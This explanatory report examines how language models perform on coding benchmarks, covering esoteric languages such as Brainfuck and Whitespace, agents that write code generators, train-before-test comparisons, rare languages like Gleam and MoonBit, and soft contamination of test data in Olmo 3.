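| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and execution can move in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Programs consist of functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 |
| Shakespeare | Programs are plays, and the characters' dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 |

In May 2026, Python had about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, counting only repositories that their owners had tagged with the language's name.

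A small example shows how different the code looks. This Python program reads two digits typed together, such as 23, and prints their sum:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same:

```
,>,<[->+<]++++++[->--------<]>.
```

A comma reads one character into the current memory cell as a numeric code, which is 50 for "2" and 51 for "3". `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. So `[->+<]` adds the first cell's value to the second and leaves the first at zero. The second cell then contains 101, the sum of the two codes. Since the codes for digits start at 48, the program subtracts 8 six times to get 53, the code for "5", and the full stop prints that digit.

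The Brainfuck program works only for sums below 10. If the input is 78, it should add 7 and 8 and print 15, but it prints a question mark, the character with code 63. The addition problem in EsoLang-Bench also includes negative numbers and numbers with several digits, and Brainfuck has no command for reading or printing either kind.

### Direct answers

The designers tested five models: GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt for an esoteric language included the language's full instruction set and some short examples, so a model didn't need to know the language in advance. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. The published results for these two languages don't include o4-mini.

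The best result in the esoteric languages was 9 problems out of 80, or 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times. Before each revision, it received the tests' inputs, the expected outputs and its program's actual output. Every problem that any model solved in an esoteric language was an easy one, and no model solved anything in Whitespace. With a single answer and no feedback, the models averaged between 0.8% and 1.5% over the five languages. Even pass@8 averaged at most 2.5%, so bad luck on a single attempt doesn't explain the low scores.

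Adding three solved problems to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.505). The three problems came from the benchmark's easy level. If they were still scored, as the constant total of 80 problems suggests, a model could have gained almost 4 points by copying the solutions. Examples can help more in other languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that models given documentation and a few examples wrote some correct code in four other esoteric languages, though far less than in common languages.

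Programs fail mainly in two ways. They break the language's grammar and don't compile, or they run and give the wrong output, as the Brainfuck program above does when the input is 78. Of GPT-5.4's direct answers in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% didn't compile, while 35% to 60% ran and gave wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% didn't compile. The designers conclude that the model never learned the grammar of the rarest languages, and that in the less rare ones it can write valid code but can't translate the algorithm into the few commands available.

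The repository counts only partly support this explanation. The models did best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer repositories. Syntax errors are also easier to make in some of the languages than in others. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, so almost any text is a valid program if its brackets match. In Whitespace, the models kept adding visible characters, such as an introduction in English, even when told not to. The designers say in one place that these characters are ignored and in another that they kept the programs from compiling. If the interpreter (the software that runs the programs) was stricter than the language requires, that may explain some of the failures.

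### Agents that can run their code

The models in this experiment couldn't run code themselves, while the designer who wrote reference solutions to check that the problems were solvable had both the documentation and an interpreter. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models similar resources. They tested six agents (models inside a harness) on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

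Each agent worked through all the problems in one long session per language. It could run programs without limit and keep its files from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem and was told only how many of the six hidden tests each one passed. This scoring is therefore more lenient than pass@1. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved and, for comparison, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported faults in well-known Python projects.

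| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
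| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The agents' mean scores are up to 88.4 points apart, compared with 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because the SWE-bench figures come from developers' own reports and a public leaderboard, which used different harnesses, and contamination may have raised some of them. Scores also vary more on other common tests than on SWE-bench. The range is 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench, although the LiveCodeBench range is almost entirely due to Haiku, since the other five agents are within 3.2 points of each other.

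Chance had little effect on the esoteric-language scores. Sharma and colleagues ran three sessions for every agent and language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. The harness also seems to matter little for the strongest agents. Opus and GPT-5.4 solved one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when run in a harness called OpenCode instead of their developers' own.

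Kimi's score, the lowest, is more doubtful than the others. Kimi ran only in OpenCode, and the paper lists its identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", so the researchers may have tested a different version from K2.5. Without Kimi, the range is still 75 points.

Both experiments tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, if the label is right. Their direct answers were almost equally poor, averaging 1.5% and 1.0%, but once they could run code and keep files, GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems and Kimi K2.5 solved about a ninth.

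The results for Whitespace changed the most. No model had solved any of its problems directly, but three agents now solved all 80, and even Haiku solved 65. This shows that current models can handle these problems and use the instruction set. They seem to have failed earlier because they had to write long sequences of invisible characters by hand. Before starting on the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program that translated readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks.

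### Programs that write programs

Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, in which an agent writes a program in a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. Opus wrote its Brainfuck solutions to the first three problems directly. For the fourth, adding two integers, it first submitted a 1,884-character program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. Opus reused the Python code for later problems.

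A much smaller generator shows why this helps:

```python
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def add_into(a, b):
    return "[-" + go(a, b) + "+" + go(b, a) + "]"
```

The first function produces the commands for moving from cell `a` to cell `b`. The second produces a loop that empties one cell into another. Calling `add_into(0, 1)` gives `[->+<]`, the loop from the earlier example, and `add_into(0, 4)` gives `[->>>>+<<<<]`. A person or model writing Brainfuck directly has to track the position and contents of every cell, and one missing `>` can break everything after it. With a generator, Python counts the steps, and the program can reuse a working function hundreds of times. Opus's generator also assigned cells to variables and did arithmetic digit by digit, including handling minus signs.

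To find out how much the strategy contributed, the researchers prohibited it for the two strongest agents. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The generator's language mattered less. Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 with each.

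The drop may overstate the effect of metaprogramming. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the agents' access to the command line, which the agents could have used for other things, such as preparing tests. But the result doesn't depend on this ban alone, since Opus's files show that generators produced its solutions from the fourth problem on.

Metaprogramming also doesn't explain the whole difference between strong and weak agents. Even under the ban, Opus and GPT-5.4 solved more than twice as many Brainfuck problems as Sonnet, which solved 12 while allowed to use generators. In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 had solved at most 5 Brainfuck problems, even with feedback from the tests.

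An agent that gets a high score this way has moved most of the work into a language it knows from training, so the score doesn't show that it writes Brainfuck well. This makes no difference to a user who only needs a working program, but it may matter to a company with its own internal language, because its programmers would have to maintain either the generator or thousands of lines of machine-written code.

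### Giving weaker agents more help

If weaker agents fail only because they run out of attempts, more attempts should help them. Sharma and colleagues let the Claude agents run code up to 3, 5, 15 or 30 times on each problem, or without limit. Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Haiku solved hardly any problems in either language at any limit.

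The paper also concludes that more output tokens help only the stronger agents, but the researchers didn't vary the number of tokens in a separate experiment. They recorded how many tokens the three Claude agents used on the first 20 problems in the main sessions. Opus solved all 20 in both languages with fewer tokens than Sonnet, and in Befunge-98 it needed about half as many. Once Opus had a working generator, it used fewer tokens on later problems. Haiku stopped making progress early. This is evidence that Opus didn't do better by using more tokens, but it can't show what Haiku would do if it could use more.

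In another experiment, three weaker agents received the strategy itself. One version was written advice, based mainly on Opus's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them and correct the generator instead of its output. The other version added working code. Neither included solutions to the benchmark's problems. The table shows how many problems each agent solved out of 80.

| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
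|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

For Brainfuck, the code included functions for assigning cells, moving between them, calculating with decimal digits and printing numbers. With this code, Sonnet solved as many problems as Opus had on its own, but Haiku still couldn't put the parts together. The researchers conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini knew what to do but couldn't build the tools for it. The Brainfuck results fit that conclusion, but the code gave the models more than a strategy. Reading, calculating and printing numbers is the hard part of many of these problems, and the code already handled much of it.

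The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The only code the researchers supplied for that language was a simple simulator for running programs, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 15 problems with advice alone and 64 when it also had the simulator. Perhaps the simulator was easier to modify or to call from the model's own test programs, but the paper doesn't test this.

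### Rare languages and difficult languages

Esoteric languages are difficult by design as well as rare, so low scores in them might be weak evidence about the effect of training data. Even an expert would find it tedious to add two long numbers in Brainfuck. EsoLang-Bench argues in an appendix that difficulty alone doesn't push accuracy down to a few percent, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. It adds that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. It also cites a test of recognising convex functions in which accuracy declined gradually as the formulas became more deeply nested, whereas accuracy on its own benchmark dropped abruptly between easy and medium problems.

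The olympiad comparison is weak because a hard proof needs a good idea, while a long Brainfuck program needs thousands of small steps without a mistake. The comparison with Rust is closer, but Rust has ordinary variables, functions and loops, and a great deal of public code, so it shows only that moderate scarcity does little harm in a conventional language. The designers accept that their experiment can't prove that scarce data caused the low scores. They say that proving this would require constructing an artificial language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

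The follow-up doesn't separate the effects of difficulty and rarity either. A generator greatly reduces the bookkeeping, which suggests that difficulty was important. But it also reduces how much unfamiliar code the model has to write, so it would also help if rarity were the main problem.

Conventional languages are better suited to separating the effect of a language's rarity from that of its difficulty. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. A large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. The models worked as agents and could run all the tests. Their accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. Token use differed more, with agents producing between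 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python on the same problem. Qwen3.6 typically needed one turn to reach its first correct program in Python, but six in OCaml. Some agents wrote a Python version first, a milder form of the detour that Opus took in Brainfuck.

Accuracy falls when a conventional language is almost absent from the training data. Giagnorio and colleagues translated 227 difficult problems into nine languages and gave them to GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models without documentation or examples.

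| Languages | GitHub repositories | Pass@1, depending on model and language |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | about 59% to 89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27% to 84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0% to 1% |

Gleam and MoonBit have mostly the same kinds of constructs as common languages, so unusual design can't explain scores near zero. The models lacked information about the two languages. Most of the public code in both was written after the training cutoffs of the models whose cutoffs are known. The overlap between the first two rows shows that repository counts predict accuracy poorly once a language has a moderate amount of code. A strong model in a less common language can do better than a weak one in Python. These are older models without tools, and current agents with a compiler and a manual might do far better.

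Recent models still have this weakness when they answer directly. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating long algebraic formulas. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks that depend on FORM's own conventions. On 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% and Gemma 4 solved 6.2%. The paper describes FORM as nearly absent from the models' training data, but GLM-5.3 must have learned some FORM to solve almost half of these tasks. The models differed more on tasks where they could combine a little knowledge of the language with general programming skill. A later section covers the languages used to write machine-checked proofs, for which training data is also scarce.

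The strongest evidence that a lack of training data causes low accuracy is that accuracy rose when data was added. Giagnorio and colleagues continued training two Qwen models on the small amount of public Gleam and MoonBit code, after removing files that matched the test problems. Pass@1 on the difficult problems rose to about 15%. This worked only on base models, which continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions, because further training can damage that ability. The researchers then calculated how instruction training had changed the numbers inside one of these models and added the same changes to the version trained on the new languages. This raised accuracy above 25%, close to the lowest score in the middle group of languages.

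## Giving every model the same training before the test

Extra training helped with Gleam and MoonBit, and it can also show how much of a gap between models comes from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all 56 models they tested the same training for a task before the test, a method now called train-before-test. Experiments with this method have used question-answering and mathematics tests, not programming tasks, so any conclusions about code are inferences.

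### Newer and older models with equal computing power

The 56 models were all base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them at November 2023 because that is about when developers began to report practices such as mixing exam-style questions into pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. They compared the two groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out a solution.

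Newer models often had more computing power behind them, which alone would make them more accurate. The researchers therefore fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- *A* is a model's accuracy on the test.
- *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point on the logarithmic scale below which models only guess.
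- α is how quickly accuracy rises with log *C* above that point.
- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options.
- ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

For example, Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives *C* = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³. The equation gives similar values for the two models, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

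As released, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, which means they trained it further on a small, chosen set of data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the groups were half a point apart on both tests, which is not statistically significant, and the newer models were slightly behind on MMLU.

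Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it. Before the training, all the Pythia models scored no better than chance, while the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly superior. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models trained with similar computing power had similar accuracy.

Large models still did much better than small ones after the training, so it didn't simply make all models equal. The fitted equation explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The training settings don't seem to have favoured older models. When the researchers picked the best of five learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model) for the newer models only, those models led by just half a point on MMLU.

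### Recreating the gap on purpose

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides practice, such as architecture and data quality. To isolate the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the same task data. They compared these copies with the models they had not fine-tuned, then trained both groups on the task. The table shows the gap in percentage points at equal computing power.

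| Groups compared | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after equal training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies and untreated older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after equal training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The copies differ from their originals only in the extra training, so practice alone can produce a gap as large as the one between newer and older models. This doesn't prove that practice caused the newer models' lead. But that lead almost disappeared after all the models received the same training, which would be unlikely if the newer models had another large advantage.

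The researchers also split the newer models' lead into the part due to practice and the remainder. Practice accounted for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The remainder was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough that the newer models could still have an advantage of up to about 6 points beyond the effect of practice.

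This causal reading depends on two main assumptions. One is that fine-tuning at the end has about the same effect as including similar material in pretraining. As support, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their computing power and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, but only about 52% of the time after the older models were fine-tuned, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

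The other assumption is that the extra training is enough to make differences in earlier practice irrelevant. It wasn't fully enough on two harder tests, where the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the training data didn't match these tests closely enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points after training and was no longer significant.

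That result supports their explanation for MMLU Pro. But whenever a gap remains, someone can say that the training data wasn't relevant enough, and only another experiment can show whether that is true.

### Rankings on 24 tests

If practice with particular tests distorts comparisons, preparing every model equally for each test should make the rankings on different tests more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 tests of language understanding, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each test's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. None of the tests involved code, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

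They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Average tau rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after training. If there are no ties, two tests agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after.

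Training improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Agreement between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, was surprisingly low before training, at 0.55, and rose to 0.84 afterward. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a much weaker kind of preparation, raised the average for all tests only to 0.61.

To find out how many separate abilities the scores reflect, Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. This factor explained 70% of the variation before training and 86% after. Models' scores on it rose with the computing power used in pretraining. The researchers conclude that one underlying factor dominates what these models can achieve, and that many of the other apparent differences came from unequal exposure to the tests.

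Much of this agreement comes from the wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, because larger models tend to score higher on every test. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average agreement was 0.19 before training and 0.28 after. Even after training, two tests on average ranked more than a third of the model pairs in opposite orders. The single factor would therefore be little help in choosing between similar models.

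The ranking after training doesn't seem to be an artefact of the training. For base models, Zhang and colleagues could largely predict the ranking from how well the models had predicted new text from 2025 before they were given this training, with an average tau of 0.78. The average tau was only 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

Other research finds several distinct abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and derived an ability profile for each of 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning. One scale rates how unusual a question is, so researchers can allow for familiarity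 without training any model. The two results are compatible, because one factor can explain most of the variation in a mixed group of models while smaller differences determine which of two particular models does better.

### Training on the questions without the answers

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

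Test-time reinforcement learning alignment, a method proposed in March 2026, needs almost no data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the method's first stage, the model trains on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. In the second, it writes 32 answers to each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common result. If 20 of the 32 answers are "12", those 20 are rewarded, whether or not 12 is the right answer.

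The model never sees the answers to the test questions it trains on. Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models hadn't merely adapted to particular questions.

The first stage can be essential. Without it, one model meant to diagnose patients learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. The majority vote kept rewarding that answer, and the model's accuracy was 25%.

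Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the original papers, the tuned versions were on average 27 points more accurate than the base model. After every model went through the alignment, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model was more accurate than several of the tuned ones.

Some of the 27 points may come from differences in how the original papers ran their tests, since only the scores after alignment come from a single set-up. In a smaller comparison on MATH500, for example, a base Llama model had a published score of 0.6% and a version called Oat-Zero had 50.0%. After alignment, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The gap narrowed mainly because the base model improved, but Oat-Zero's score also fell by 3.7 points, which a change in prompt or settings could explain.

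DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, kept its lead over the base model even though answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, which probably hurts a model that reasons at length. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a stronger model can add reasoning ability that alignment doesn't provide. Models of the same size can therefore still differ after the same training, so the method doesn't simply rank models by size.

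### What carries over to code

Wang and Heckel say that their method is poorly suited to code, because agreement between sampled programs does not reliably show that they are correct. Ordinary train-before-test does not have this problem, since many programming problems come with solutions. Yet no one seems to have run the full experiment for code, giving many models of known computing power the same training and scoring them by running their programs.

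The closest comparisons involve only two models each. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) trained two models of similar size, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-6.7B and CodeLlama-Python-7B, on the same collections of programming instructions. It tested them on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems), and stricter versions of both. DeepSeek-Coder averaged 66.1% after training on a full collection, while CodeLlama's best average was 52.9%. More of the same data would probably not have closed this gap, because CodeLlama did best with a selected 30% and DeepSeek-Coder did about as well with 40% as with all of it.

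*Fixing It in Post* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B on the same four mixtures of general data. The training helped Llama to program but had no measurable effect on SmolLM2. Llama scored between 54.5% and 58.5% on code, while SmolLM2 scored 1.83% with every mixture, or 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and often produced empty functions.

Both comparisons show that giving models the same training doesn't remove every difference in coding accuracy. They can't show how much of a gap came from unequal exposure, because the models in each pair also differ in their earlier training, and those in the second pair differ in size. A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the code a model may already have been trained on.

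A stricter approach is to retrain every model from scratch on the same data. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 older code models in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, and compared only models of matching size. This separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. However, they scored generated code mainly by its similarity to a reference, not by running it.

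Part of the result probably carries over to code. Code tests also have formats that a model can practise, such as completing a function from its description or reading input in a particular way, and Egli and Balebako found that many failures were misunderstandings of this kind. Codex also scored higher on HumanEval after practice with stand-alone functions. Equal training closed the gap on GSM8K too, which resembles programming more than MMLU does because a solution has several steps that must all be right.

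But learning to pick one of four letters is much easier than learning a programming language or a large library. Even the extra training in Gleam and MoonBit left most of the difficult problems unsolved. Preparing models equally for code may require far more data than it did for multiple-choice questions, and that data may not exist for rare languages.

The method also can't compare most of the strongest current models, because outsiders can't retrain them freely. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult. Testers can instead give these models the same documentation and worked examples, but the modest gain from five examples in the prompt suggests that this is only a partial substitute.

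### Whether familiarity counts as capability

Giving every model the same fine-tuning may erase real differences as well as superficial ones. A model that learned mathematics from better data is better at mathematics, but fine-tuning on 600,000 worked problems could teach an older model the same skill. Equal scores after fine-tuning would then show that the older model can catch up with little extra training, not that it was equally good before.

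There is good evidence that the difference on MMLU came mainly from the question format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues posed the questions without listing the options, the newer models' lead disappeared, as it had on ARC and HellaSwag. Even with no extra training, the two groups were only 0.8 points apart, which is not significant.

GSM8K had no such check. Wang and Heckel's results are more informative about mathematics, because a model can't learn much from one solved problem. Their base models must already have had most of the necessary skill, although some Qwen models improve even with random rewards (discussed in a later section). Equal training also can't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test problems.

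A more practical objection is that most users run a model as its developer released it, without fine-tuning, and a correct program is just as useful to them if it results from prior practice. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and distinguish a model's potential, which train-before-test measures, from its performance when first deployed. Potential is relevant to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own code, while other users need to know how the model performs as released.

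Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. By the same analogy, someone picking a team for Mexico City should want the altitude-trained runners, but their results there would be a weaker guide to how they would run at sea level.

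The same applies to a buyer of a coding model. Suppose model A solves 80% of tasks that look like the benchmark and 55% of other tasks, while model B solves 70% and 65%. A leads by 10 points on the benchmark, but if half of the buyer's tasks look like the benchmark, both models solve 67.5% of the buyer's tasks overall. If fewer than half do, B is the better choice. A's familiarity with benchmark-like tasks is a real ability in this example, but it helps with only some of the buyer's tasks.

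Training a model on one kind of coding task often doesn't make it better at other kinds. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports six fine-tuning experiments on writing, completing or repairing code. Each improved performance on the kind of task used in training but brought no consistent gain on the others. Seven models tuned for SWE-bench got worse in 18 of 28 comparisons on other benchmarks and better in 10. That split could be chance, so it isn't strong evidence that the tuning did harm, but it gives no sign of a general improvement.

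## Test problems that were in the training data

Giving models the same fine-tuning can't undo exposure to the test problems themselves, so developers try to keep those problems out of the training data, usually by searching it for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what such searches miss. They studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public.

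### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training example that contains a test problem word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate looks different, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test problem. It may restate the task, describe a more general one, or supply the key idea. Soft contamination means that the training data contains semantic duplicates.

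For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, [3]]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end. A file in Olmo 3's training data solves the same problem with a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share almost no lines, so a search for matching text won't match them.

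Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, made up of a random 1% of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data, the examples that taught it to follow instructions and solve problems. They used a separate model to turn every passage and test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took passages from the most similar 0.1%, up to 100 from each of five datasets. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to flag duplicates of the problem and Gemini 3 Pro to check the flagged passages.

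Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest website. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The usual filters would have caught few of these duplicates. The filter used for GPT-3, which looks for 13 consecutive words in common, removes 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. Together, all the filters the researchers tried remove 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

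The researchers call these rates lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and Gemini missed some duplicates that people had identified. But a problem counts as contaminated if just one of up to 500 passages is labeled a duplicate, so even rare false alarms can inflate the rates. If the final check wrongly labeled 0.3% of non-duplicates as duplicates, those errors alone would mark more than three quarters of the problems as contaminated. Rare false alarms don't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled passages were duplicates. For CodeForces, a more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

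### Gains on problems the model had not seen

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark (the seen half) and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark, which was HumanEval for MBPP and a collection of detective puzzles called TrueDetective for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The table shows accuracy in percent.

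| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MBPP** | | | |
| None | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar passages, not duplicates | | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **MuSR** | | | |
| None | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
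| Similar passages, not duplicates | | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |

The paper measures gains on the seen and unseen halves from the same starting score. Exact duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected if the model had memorised solutions. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves.

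The MBPP gains on unseen problems are uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a 7.2-point gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as unrelated. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is about 2.2 times its standard error. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the fine-tuning data. Imitation can't explain all of the MBPP gain, because the exact duplicates also came with such solutions and did little for unseen problems.

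On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact duplicates of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other half, while semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes hurt. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

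A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages are duplicates of an MBPP problem, then about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate that problem. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 problems into a set of 10,000 examples. They trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on this set and on a clean one. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on unseen problems, although part of Olmo 3's lead arose because its clean version got worse. The rate is realistic for a single MBPP problem but perhaps not for a whole test, because MuSR duplicates made up 5% of the training data in this experiment, and the search of Olmo 3's real data had found none.

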